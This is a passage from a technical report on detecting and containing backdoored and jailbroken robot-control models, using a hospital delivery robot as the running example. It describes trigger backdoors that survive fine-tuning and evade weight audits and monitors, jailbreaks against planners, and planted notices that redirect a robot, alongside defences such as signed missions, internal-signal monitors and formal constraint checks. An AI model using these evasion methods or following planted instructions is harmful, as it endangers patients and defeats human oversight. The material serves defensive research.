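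The strongest physical evidence comes from *TrapVLA*, which defines success strictly and reports good performance without the trigger. Without it, the arm completed 93% of its tasks with an eggplant and all of them with a cup. When the instruction included a trigger phrase, the arm produced the failure the attacker had chosen in at least 28 of 30 trials for every combination of object and failure. The tests covered only two simple tabletop tasks in a laboratory, but the attack needed only a few ordinary words at the start of an instruction, with no trigger object on the table and no access to the arm.

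## Detecting and containing a backdoored model

The hospital has its best chance of avoiding the "cold-chain priority" backdoor before it installs the adapter, when it can still ask where the file came from, examine it and refuse it. Once the robot is in service, a defence has to detect the backdoor as it activates or block the resulting command.

### What a signature proves

The first step is to record which base model and adapter the robot uses, who trained them, on what data, and who has changed the files since. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends signed provenance records that link the finished model to its datasets, preprocessing and fine-tuning stages. If an adapter later turns out to be malicious, these records also help the hospital find every other robot that uses it.

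The next step is to check that the adapter file is the one its publisher released. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the user then recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. A match shows that nobody swapped or altered the adapter on its way to the hospital.

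An adapter with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, because the publisher may have trained it in deliberately or unknowingly used poisoned data. An outsider can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no independent party can do this with a trained model, so a tampered model can keep a valid chain of signatures.

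Compression gives attackers another opportunity to add a backdoor. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision (quantisation) so that it fits on smaller hardware, and the person who publishes the compressed copy usually isn't the original developer. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. Tampering at this stage is easier to detect, because if the converter signs a list of the exact inputs and settings, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

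The signature should cover the system prompt as well as the weights, since an attacker can hide a malicious rule in the prompt, as in one version of TrojanRobot. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) recommends signing and verifying the whole release, including prompt templates, wrapper code and settings. If the hospital fine-tunes the model itself, it has to calculate and sign a new hash, because the old one will no longer match.

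### Why acceptance tests pass a backdoored model

*BadVLA* (2025) shows that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. The attack trains a VLA to represent images that contain the trigger very differently from other images, while leaving its normal behaviour almost intact. In simulation, the backdoored OpenVLA completed about 96% of its tasks without the trigger, compared with about 97% for the unaltered model. It completed none when the camera image contained the trigger, a small block of pixels.

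Running more tests helps only if some of them contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the phrase "cold-chain priority", which appears in one order out of every thousand. A trial of 200 ordinary deliveries then has an 82% chance of never including it (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). Testers can improve their odds by varying the wording, objects, starting poses and floor surfaces, but they still have to guess what the trigger might be.

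### Inspecting the data and the weights

A backdoor can be visible in the training data. In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's poisoned dataset, more than a third of the examples paired the phrase "robot car" with a left turn, whatever the order was. Anyone who read the file would soon notice the pattern. But their attacker publishes only the adapter, so the hospital would never see the data.

Large datasets are much harder to check. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on a vision-language model that needed to poison fewer than one training example in a million. A reviewer who read 10,000 random examples would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Watching recorded demonstrations may not help either, because a trigger like the starting pose that Guo and colleagues used adds no object to the scene.

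Adapters are small enough to analyse directly. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 statistics about its weight changes and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier correctly labelled every test adapter for three language models as backdoored or clean, without running the models or knowing the triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports separating the two groups perfectly using simple weight statistics. Its behavioural test depended on choosing test phrases that overlapped with the unknown trigger.

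These results make a weight scan worth running, but the language models tested had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and didn't control robots. An attacker who trained an adapter differently might not leave the same marks in its weights.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an LLM read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When it read a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, along with one of 48 clean adapters. Part of the problem was that one table in the summary covered a component these adapters don't change, so it was empty. The weights may therefore still have contained evidence of the backdoors, but the result suggests that a hospital should check outputs as well as weights.

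A scanner can also search for the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built one called AMDET for text encoders, the components that turn words into numbers for models such as OpenAI's CLIP. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger draws attention away from the other words and makes the internal representations of all the words very similar. AMDET searches for an artificial input that has this effect. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was 89.9% across 3,600 models. Each scan took about five minutes on one graphics card.

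AMDET also found naturally occurring backdoor-like features in the official CLIP model, so it needs an extra step to filter these out. It searches only for fixed text triggers and wouldn't find a backdoor triggered by a mug.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for one class of neural networks, the person who trained the model can keep a secret trigger that nobody else can find with a feasible amount of computation, even with the complete weights. A scan that finds no backdoor is therefore useful evidence, but it can't guarantee that the model has none.

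### Why clean retraining may fail

A hospital will often fine-tune a downloaded VLA on its own tasks, but this may not erase a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack called INFUSE to survive fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changes a VLA's vision and language components 100 to 1,000 times less than the components that handle joint positions and produce movements, so INFUSE puts the backdoor in the vision and language components.

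The table gives ASRs after the user has fine-tuned the model on clean data.

| Model and setting | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

Attack success rate (ASR) here measures how far the trigger lowers task success compared with a normal model. On the real arm, the normal model completed only 29.3% of tasks, while the INFUSE model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. The backdoor clearly had an effect, but an ASR of 79.8% doesn't mean the arm did what an attacker wanted in four runs out of five.

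The BadVLA column conflicts with the original BadVLA study, which reported ASRs of 71% to 100% after fine-tuning on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, but they also had an interest in showing that the older attack fades. The two studies may also have retrained different parts of the model, or for different lengths of time. Fine-tuning still left a working backdoor in many cases, so the hospital shouldn't count it as a defence.

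Retraining works much better when the defender has the trigger. *TMT* (2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the backdoored model. One copy stays fixed and provides the movements the robot makes when the trigger is absent. The other learns to make those movements whether or not the trigger is present. For three backdoors, task success with the trigger rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and normal performance changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

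This repair only works on a backdoor that somebody has already found, because the training needs examples that contain the trigger. It might also leave a second backdoor with a different trigger untouched. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which is about models that write software, calls for removal methods that provide verifiable evidence that a backdoor is gone. A test showing that the known trigger no longer works does not provide that evidence.

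### Monitoring the model's internal signals

If a backdoor gets past all of these checks, the robot's operator can still watch for the moment it activates. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, do this without retraining the model or knowing the trigger. Their monitor divides the camera image into patches and calculates how uncertain the model is about each patch, at each layer of the network:

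uncertainty = V ÷ (E + 2V)

V is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary. E is the total evidence, which grows as the model's internal scores for those entries rise. In a normal scene, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. When the trigger appears, it becomes low and nearly uniform in the later layers. The defence uses this difference in five steps:

1. The operator runs the robot on ordinary tasks, and the monitor records the model's normal signals.
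2. The monitor combines several of these signals into one risk score and sets a threshold above nearly all the scores from the clean runs.
3. While the robot works, the monitor flags any observation whose score exceeds the threshold.
4. It then looks for the cause. It picks out patches that receive unusually strong attention in the later layers, covers small groups of them in turn and recalculates the score. A group counts as the cause only if covering it brings the score back to normal. In the main tests, a group could take up no more than 16 of the 256 patches.
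5. It fills in that region to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the VLA. If no region passes the test, the monitor reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

The fourth step is the most important. A cup that the robot is about to pick up also attracts attention, but covering it shouldn't return an abnormal score to normal.

Fu and colleagues compared this defence with simpler ones on OpenVLA in simulation. In this test, weight auditing means comparing the model with a clean original and resetting the 20% of components that have changed most. The figures are average attack success rates (ASRs), measured as the share of normal task success lost when the trigger is present.

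| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing the camera image | 100% | 100% |
| Adding noise to the image | 100% | 100% |
| Weight auditing | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The INFUSE models had already gone through clean fine-tuning, so the 100% in the first row independently supports the claim that this backdoor survives it. Weight auditing looks even weaker in Zhou and colleagues' own test, where it lowered INFUSE's ASR only from 95.3% to 90.4%. It also needs a clean original for comparison, which the hospital won't have if the backdoor was already in the base model. Fu and colleagues also tried pruning suspicious units from the network, but this largely destroyed the robot's ability to do its ordinary tasks.

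TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and raised no false alarm in 2,000 clean runs. Most of the remaining failures came after detection, when the monitor covered the wrong region or the repaired image wasn't good enough for the task.

Even with no false alarms in 2,000 runs, the true rate could be about 0.15%. At that rate, a robot making 100 deliveries a day could raise a false alarm roughly once a week, which a hospital could probably tolerate. But the operator needs enough clean runs to set the threshold. In a separate test on recorded signals, the false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40.

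The monitor is fast enough for a working robot. It added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds to each decision in clean runs, and up to about 50 milliseconds in runs with a trigger.

TrustVLA also worked well on a real arm with a purple block as the trigger, though the recovery was less complete. Out of 30 runs, the backdoored arm put strawberries in a bowl in 17 without the trigger, one with it, and 15 with both the trigger and TrustVLA. In a stacking task, the corresponding figures were 28, one and 24.

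### Triggers that the monitor cannot cover up

TrustVLA suits small visual triggers because covering the patch or object removes the cause, and Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers of this kind. The trigger in Guo and colleagues' attack is a starting pose. The model's internal signals might still look abnormal and set off an alarm, but the monitor would have no trigger region to cover, and filling in part of the image could hide something the robot needs. The best result would be a safe stop. A trigger phrase in the order or a colour filter over the whole image raises the same problem.

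TrustVLA also misses some visible triggers. *TMT* retested it on two other attacks. GoBA uses a physical box as its trigger and makes the robot pick up that box instead of the requested object. DropVLA makes the gripper open when the word "carefully" and a red dot appear together. TrustVLA detected only 18% of GoBA runs and 0.4% of DropVLA runs when the clean runs did not include the tested tasks. When the clean runs covered every task, the detection rates were still only 18.6% and 10%.

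An attacker who knows about a monitor can also try to train a backdoor that keeps the model's internal signals normal. Fu and colleagues tested two such backdoors on only one set of tasks and detected all 50 triggered runs of each. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) have since designed robot backdoors to escape detection.

### Detecting backdoors during unfamiliar tasks

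A new ward or a new kind of package can cause harmless changes in a model's internal signals. TMT, a detector published in October 2026, is meant to distinguish these from changes caused by a backdoor. One part learns which inputs normally follow the previous one. The other learns how the model's internal representation normally changes from one layer to the next. Either part can raise an alarm.

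The researchers trained TMT on clean runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on the other seven. The delay is the average number of policy queries (requests to the VLA for its next chunk of actions) between the trigger and the alarm.

| Attack | Runs detected | False alarms in clean runs | Delay in policy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
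| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

None of the ten other detectors in the comparison came close to TMT's detection rates on GoBA and DropVLA without many more false alarms. Still, a false alarm rate of 8.57% would mean eight or nine needless stops in every 100 deliveries. The delay in detecting DropVLA also matters because each query can produce several movements. If the backdoor opens the gripper while the robot is holding a knife, an alarm five queries later is too late. The average delay also excludes runs in which TMT never detected the attack.

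A more serious limitation is that the second part of TMT chooses which pair of layers to watch only after the first part has caught a backdoor during a familiar task. All the figures in the table assume this has already happened. On unfamiliar tasks, the first part alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. A hospital that had never caught an attack would start with detection rates closer to these.

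TMT also detected every GoBA run on a real arm doing two unfamiliar tasks, with no false alarms. But that test may have been easy, because a much simpler anomaly detector did equally well on it after catching almost nothing in the simulated GoBA test. TMT doesn't have to find a region of the image to cover, so it might also catch a trigger in the robot's pose, though the study didn't include one.

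### Asking a second model to check each command

Both monitors need access to the VLA's internal signals, which a hospital may not get if another company hosts the model. When a planner writes readable commands, a second model can check them without that access. Xie and Wei-Kocsis put a separate LLM, Llama-3-8B, between their backdoored planner and the robot's control program. The LLM compares the user's order with the proposed JSON command and blocks the command if they don't match.

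With the verifier in place, the attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, and performance on normal orders stayed about the same. The verifier can work without information about the trigger. If the nurse asks for Station 101 and the command names the storeroom, the verifier can detect the mismatch whatever caused it.

The check increased the delay between order and movement from under 1 second to 8 or 9 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot that keeps moving during the check covers 4 to 4.5 metres, enough to pass a doorway or reach a person before the correction arrives. Waiting for approval before each movement is safer, but the sample commands in the experiment last only one second each, so the robot would spend most of its time standing still. If a planner sent one destination for a whole trip, the delay would occur only once. Commands to stop should probably skip the check.

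A smaller verifier might be faster, but the researchers got inconsistent judgements from models with about 3 billion parameters. The verifier also has to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. If the hospital loaded the same poisoned adapter into both models, the verifier could approve the first model's mistakes.

One triggered command in five still got through, which is too many for a robot carrying medicine. The verifier has less information to check against when an order is vague, such as "take this to the usual place", because many destinations would seem to match. It can't check a VLA at all, because a VLA doesn't produce a readable command. Formal rules can check some plans without a second language model, but they also require a readable plan.

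## Checking the plan before the robot moves

The verifier in the ROS 2 experiment compared each command with the user's order. That works for a backdoor but not for a jailbreak, because a jailbroken model's command matches the order. A stronger check compares the plan with something the attacker didn't write. A *safety check* tests whether a proposed action is physically safe, and an *authorisation check* tests whether it belongs to the task an authorised person approved. A robot needs both, because a plan can pass one and fail the other.

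### From a general rule to a constraint

Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, a safety check for planners that write readable plans. Before the robot starts work, its designer supplies a list of the robot's functions and a few rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect people's privacy, don't harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

A rule like "don't harm anyone" doesn't specify which actions would be harmful in the robot's current surroundings. RoboGuard therefore gives the rules and the current world model to a separate language model (GPT-4o in the experiments). This model reasons step by step about what each rule means there, then generates a set of formal constraints with a reason for each. In one example, the map showed a person in a region called `ground_21`, and the model generated a constraint barring the robot from that region because the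 robot might hit the person.

The separate model never receives the user's order, so a porter can tell the planner that the building is a film set, or that the exercise is hypothetical, without changing what this model reads. However, it does read a world model built from the robot's sensor data, so an instruction planted on a sign could presumably reach it if the map stored the wording of signs.

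The constraints use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time. `G` means "always", `F` means "eventually", `!` means "not" and `->` means "implies". The rule "never enter region 2" becomes:

```
G(!goto(region_2))
```

In words, at every step of the plan, the action is something other than going to region 2. RoboGuard wrote a subtler constraint for a doorway:

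```
G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))
```

If the robot goes to the doorway, it must later do something else, so it may pass through but not stay. A hospital would want this rule at a fire exit. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and", so a plan must satisfy every one of them.

### Running a plan through a constraint

RoboGuard turns the constraints into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one action at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The rule about region 2 needs only two states. The automaton starts in "permitted" and stays there until it reads `goto(region_2)`, which moves it permanently to "violated".

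Suppose the planner proposes four actions:

| Step | Action | State after the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(region_1)` | Permitted |
| 2 | `inspect(cabinet_1)` | Permitted |
| 3 | `goto(region_2)` | Violated |
| 4 | `goto(region_1)` | Violated |

The plan ends in "violated", so RoboGuard rejects it, even though the robot would finish in region 1. A plan with only the first two actions would pass. Any justification the planner attached to step 3 has no effect, because the automaton reads only the actions.

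Ravichandran and colleagues' algorithm either passes the whole plan or discards it and returns the safety constraints instead, although they describe this stage as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows.

Checking only actions can also miss how they will be carried out. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" and "violently" when it translated orders into function calls. If the robot's handover function has no setting for force, the automaton can't distinguish a gentle handover from a violent one.

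### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the automaton stage always returns a plan that satisfies the safety constraints, whatever the planner proposes. A jailbreak therefore cannot make the automaton accept `goto(region_2)`.

The guarantee covers the comparison between plan and constraints, but not the constraints themselves. If the separate model does not classify a hammer as a possible weapon, the automaton will correctly enforce an incomplete set of constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's failures in their experiments to missing or unsuitable constraints. The theorem also assumes that the world model is accurate and that each function does what its name suggests.

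### Results against jailbreaks

In their main tests, Ravichandran and colleagues used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, each worded in ten ways. They ran every wording in three simulated settings, for 210 attempts per attack. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreaking method. In the adaptive versions, RoboPAIR attacked the guarded robot directly and received information about RoboGuard after each attempt. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attempts in which the robot was allowed to carry out an unsafe plan.

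| Attack | What the attacker learns about RoboGuard | ASR without RoboGuard | ASR with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | Nothing | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Whether it accepted the plan | n/a | 2.5% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Its decisions and world model | n/a | 2.9% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Its decisions, constraints and reasoning | n/a | 3.8% |
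| Adaptive RoboPAIR | All of the above | n/a | 5.2% |

The last row matters most, because a determined attacker will study the defence. Even with everything visible to the attacker, only about 11 of 210 attempts succeeded. But RoboPAIR had only five rounds to refine each prompt, and an attacker with more time might find more gaps in the constraints.

The step-by-step reasoning was essential. In the office-building maps, removing it raised the ASR from 4.3% to 12.8%. Removing it and also making the model's output more random raised the ASR to 25.7%, although the same randomness had no effect when the model reasoned first. RoboGuard's safety therefore depends heavily on the quality of a language model's judgement, which the theorem doesn't cover.

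In physical trials on a Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. With only 35 attempts, the attack's true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as 8%. One trial shows why the check has to run repeatedly. The robot was ordered to find a person and drive into them, but its map didn't contain any people yet, so RoboGuard allowed it to explore. When the robot's sensors found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and stopped the robot from approaching.

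RoboGuard also allowed every harmless task, but none of those in the main tests required the robot to approach a person. They were tasks like inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding a lost computer. A delivery robot barred from every region that contains a person could never hand a package to a nurse. The hospital would instead want a rule that slows the robot near people. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that LTL may be the wrong language where the robot's dynamics matter.

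### Weaker results in other tests

Wang and colleagues found RoboGuard much less effective. In a household simulator, it reduced the share of attacks that ended in harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, and in 82% of attacks it never intervened. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the share fell by 24 percentage points although RoboGuard apparently intervened in only 18% of attacks. Wang and colleagues credit its replanning, which they think can steer the robot away from harm that the check didn't detect at first. RoboGuard also added an average of 7.6 seconds to each harmless task.

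Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard greatly reduced RoboPAIR's success rate on their own scenes, but lowered it only from 17% to 15% on one set of robot-arm images and from 25% to 24% on another. It didn't block any harmless orders.

The most likely explanation is configuration. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote their rules and function list for a wheeled robot that explores buildings. A household robot poses other dangers, such as starting a fire with a microwave. Yeke and colleagues had to supply rules and maps for scenes that came with neither, and they describe their setup as a best effort. A hospital shouldn't expect 2.3% until it has written rules for its own wards and tested them there.

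Checking actions against fixed rules, without a language model, avoids the delay. AgentSpec, which does this just before the robot takes each action, added almost no time in Wang and colleagues' tests and blocked only 3.4% of harmless orders. But 35.6% of attacks still ended in harm. Because AgentSpec checks actions one at a time, the robot may carry out part of a harmful plan before the check stops it.

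### Checking the order before planning

An order can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. If someone tells a robot to take "the bottle" from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, the plan may break no rule even though the bottle could hold either juice or medicine. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines the order before the planner starts.

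A language model first lists the hazards in the order, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, along with any important facts that are missing. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that people have written, which specifies how to prevent it. Fixed rules make the decision:

- *Reject* the order if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- *Defer* to a person if a critical fact is missing or no template covers a hazard.
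- *Authorise* the order otherwise.

("Authorise" here means that the order seems safe, not that the person giving it had permission.)

For an authorised order, SafeGate compiles the templates into a contract, which sets conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot at once. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract in simulation, then monitors the robot as it works. After a violation, the robot stays stopped, whatever the planner outputs next.

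Obi and colleagues compared the decision stage with other systems on 230 tasks. These included SELP, an earlier planner that also uses logical constraints, and GPT-4o, given the same three options in a single prompt.

| System | Safe tasks authorised | Unsafe tasks authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |

SafeGate has the best balance by far, though on a benchmark that its designers wrote. It deferred on only 28% of the ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask for more information, while GPT-4o deferred on 91%. In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks and RoboGuard authorised 28 of them, but that test contained no safe tasks. The trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

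A more serious concern for defenders is that SafeGate's language model reads the user's order, so a jailbreak could try to make it overlook a hazard. If that worked, the fixed rules would authorise the order. RoboGuard avoids this route by not showing the order to the model that writes its constraints. The benchmark contained unsafe and badly specified orders but no jailbreaks designed to mislead SafeGate, so the 0% doesn't measure how well it would resist one.

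### Safe plans that nobody authorised

All of these checks would let the robot take the medicine to the wrong room, as long as it got there safely. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) calls this *safety-compliant mission hijacking*. In its main example, a nurse station's notice redirects a hospital robot from Station 101 to Station 103. The route is clear, the speed is normal and nobody gets hurt, but the operator approved a delivery to Station 101.

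AuthGuard-R starts by turning the operator's request into a structured mission. A language model may draft it, but fixed code checks the format and the operator confirms the contents. The operator's key then signs it, so any later change invalidates the signature. A simplified mission could look like this:

```json
{
  "robot": "delivery_07",
  "actions": ["goto", "pick_up", "hand_over"],
  "object": "package_P1",
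  "destination": "station_101",
  "regions": ["pharmacy", "public_corridor", "station_101"],
  "expires": "14:30"
}
```

The planner can still choose how to do the job. Before each action, ordinary code converts the planner's output into a standard form and compares it with the mission. The robot, action, object, place, time and numerical limits must all match. A register of completed and cancelled missions prevents anyone from reusing an old one. The signature also covers the robot's identity, so a mission for a small delivery robot won't work on a stronger machine.

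AuthGuard-R also records where each piece of information came from, and applies rules about what each source may change:

| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Mission fields, by signing a new version |
| Authorised supervisor | Approval for exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted position and state software | The robot's current state |
| Camera text, overheard speech and retrieved documents | No mission fields, unless someone authenticates the source separately |
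| Planner | Nothing, though it may propose actions |

These rules solve a problem that most of the input filters could not, because the robot doesn't have to decide whether a notice is genuine or whether it is worded as an order or a statement of fact. The robot can read that Station 101 has closed and report this to the operator, but only the operator can change the destination.

The robot moves only if both checks agree:

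execute = authorised AND safe

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can't get an unauthorised action past the authorisation check without forging a signature or breaking the hash function, provided that the code and its inputs are correct. The proof doesn't cover whether the mission is sensible. If the nurse confirms the wrong destination, AuthGuard-R will enforce it.

The first test included 11 unauthorised actions, all chosen to be physically safe. A safety check alone therefore allowed all 11, while the combined checks allowed none. The combined checks allowed all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is far too few to show how often AuthGuard-R would interrupt work on a ward.

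The larger test gave real planners planted instructions, for example in text from a camera or a transcript of speech. In the adaptive version, another copy of the model rewrote the instruction based on the planner's response.

| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the instruction | AuthGuard-R rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
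| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

In total, the planners followed 109 of 240 planted instructions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. This mainly shows that the code works as designed, because Chepuri and Srivastava counted a planner as following an instruction only if its action changed a protected field of the mission, and AuthGuard-R is built to compare those fields. The difference between the planners is more informative, since it shows how much protection a hospital could lose by switching models if it relied on the planner alone.

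In an early run, the operator meant the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unwanted return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. In practice, well-written missions will probably matter more than strong signatures.

All of these tests used symbolic actions. Chepuri and Srivastava had not yet connected AuthGuard-R to a robot or a full simulator, or combined it with RoboGuard. It is therefore not yet known how well AuthGuard-R works with replanning, uncertain positions and objects the camera misidentifies.

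### Limits on motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only movements, not commands like `goto(station_101)`, so neither check has anything to read. An operator can check the order before it reaches the VLA, but if a backdoor or a sign changes the movement afterwards, the only place left to intervene is the movement itself.

Such a check has to be fast. Li and colleagues separate a slow loop, in which language models reason about the scene roughly once a second, from a fast loop that corrects each movement. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a fast filter called AEGIS for robot arms. It works in four steps:

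1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image, then names the object that the arm is most likely to hit.
2. Other software finds that object in the image and uses depth cameras to locate it in three dimensions.
3. AEGIS draws an ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and calculates the distance h between them.
4. Before each movement, it looks for the closest safe alternative to the VLA's command.

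The fourth step solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

u_VLA is the movement the VLA proposed, and u is the movement the arm will make. The condition limits how quickly the gap may close. The gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. At zero distance, it may not move any closer. If the proposed movement meets the condition, AEGIS doesn't change it. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

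Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects in the arm's way. The filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. The arm evidently finishes more often because it no longer knocks objects onto its target. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, and the VLA may fail to continue from there.

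A theorem guarantees that with AEGIS, the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. But 31% of runs still had a collision. Hu and colleagues mostly blame the vision software, which sometimes chose the wrong object or underestimated its size. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports better results on the same benchmark, with 82.8% of runs free of collisions and 81.6% of tasks completed. Its method applies the limits while the VLA generates its movements, instead of correcting each one afterwards.

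AEGIS was tested with obstacles but not against attackers. Its first step uses both the instruction and the camera image, so a hostile order or sign might make it monitor the wrong object. Simpler limits on speed and force, or a stop that depends only on a distance sensor, cannot be influenced by language. They are cruder, but an operator can apply them to a backdoored VLA without knowing the trigger.

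Motion limits cannot detect whether the arm is holding the right patient's medicine, so the hospital would need a separate test of the result, such as scanning the package's barcode before the robot leaves the pharmacy.

### Four cases on the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot has RoboGuard as its safety check, AuthGuard-R as its authorisation check, and a distance sensor that can stop the motors directly. The signed mission is to take package P1 to Station 101. Nobody has tested this combination, so the results below are predictions based on how each part works.

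| Case | Safety check | Authorisation check | Distance sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken order sends the robot into an X-ray room in use | Stops it | Stops it, unless the attacker can sign a mission for that room | Doesn't stop it |
| A notice redirects the robot to Station 103 | Allows it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| A backdoored command names the storeroom | Allows it | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
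| A false world model omits a person in the corridor | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it, if its own readings are genuine |

In the jailbreak case, the porter convinces the planner that a safety drill requires a delivery to the X-ray room. RoboGuard uses a separate model that doesn't receive the porter's claim. This model identifies the room as hazardous from the map and writes the rule `G(!goto(xray_room))`, which means the robot must never go there, so the plan fails the check. AuthGuard-R also rejects the plan because the X-ray room isn't in the signed mission.

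But the porter has a valid login. If the hospital lets porters sign missions to any room, the porter can create one for the X-ray room, and only the safety check could stop it. The safety check may not block a mission to a records office. The hospital therefore has to limit which missions each member of staff can sign.

The notice that Station 101 has closed leads to a plan to take the medicine to Station 103. Station 103 is a safe place, so the plan breaks none of RoboGuard's constraints. AuthGuard-R rejects the plan because its destination differs from the signed one. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission. A false notice can still cause a delay, but the attacker can't choose where the medicine goes.

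This protection depends on where the robot stores the location of Station 101. If an attacker changes the map so that the name `station_101` points to Station 103, the action will still match the mission, but the robot will go to the wrong room.

In the backdoor case, a nurse's order contains the trigger phrase "cold-chain priority", and the planner names the storeroom as the destination. The storeroom is safe, but it isn't in the mission. AuthGuard-R compares the plan with the mission, so it can detect the mismatch without recognizing the trigger. The comparison runs in ordinary code that the poisoned adapter can't affect. If the same model also drafts the missions, however, it might write "storeroom" into the mission itself, and the nurse would have to notice the error before confirming it.

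The format of the command also matters. The backdoor that Xie and Wei-Kocsis built produced a speed and a turning rate rather than a destination. One short left turn in a public corridor is safe and within the mission, so both checks could allow it. To catch the attack, the checks would need to predict where a series of such commands will take the robot, or check its position after each one.

Suppose a patient is sitting on the floor around a corner, but the robot's world model shows an empty corridor. False sensor data of the kind Dorzhiev used could cause this. RoboGuard would write no constraint about a person who isn't on the map, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would defeat it. AuthGuard-R would allow the trip because the destination, package and route are all correct.

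The Jackal's map was also missing a person at first, but its sensors worked properly and soon corrected the map. Here, the false data prevents that correction. A collision filter that takes its distances from the false map would fail along with the other checks. A bumper or a separate distance sensor wired to the motor controller could still stop the robot, unless the attacker has compromised that too.

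In all four cases, the command that passes the checks must also be the one that reaches the motors. The interception attack that Huang and colleagues describe replaces a command after the model has sent it, so if the checks run in the cloud, the attack can replace a command they have already approved. Both checks should therefore run on the robot, immediately before the controller, which should refuse commands from any other source.

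## Diagnosing an incident and handling cases that fit two classes

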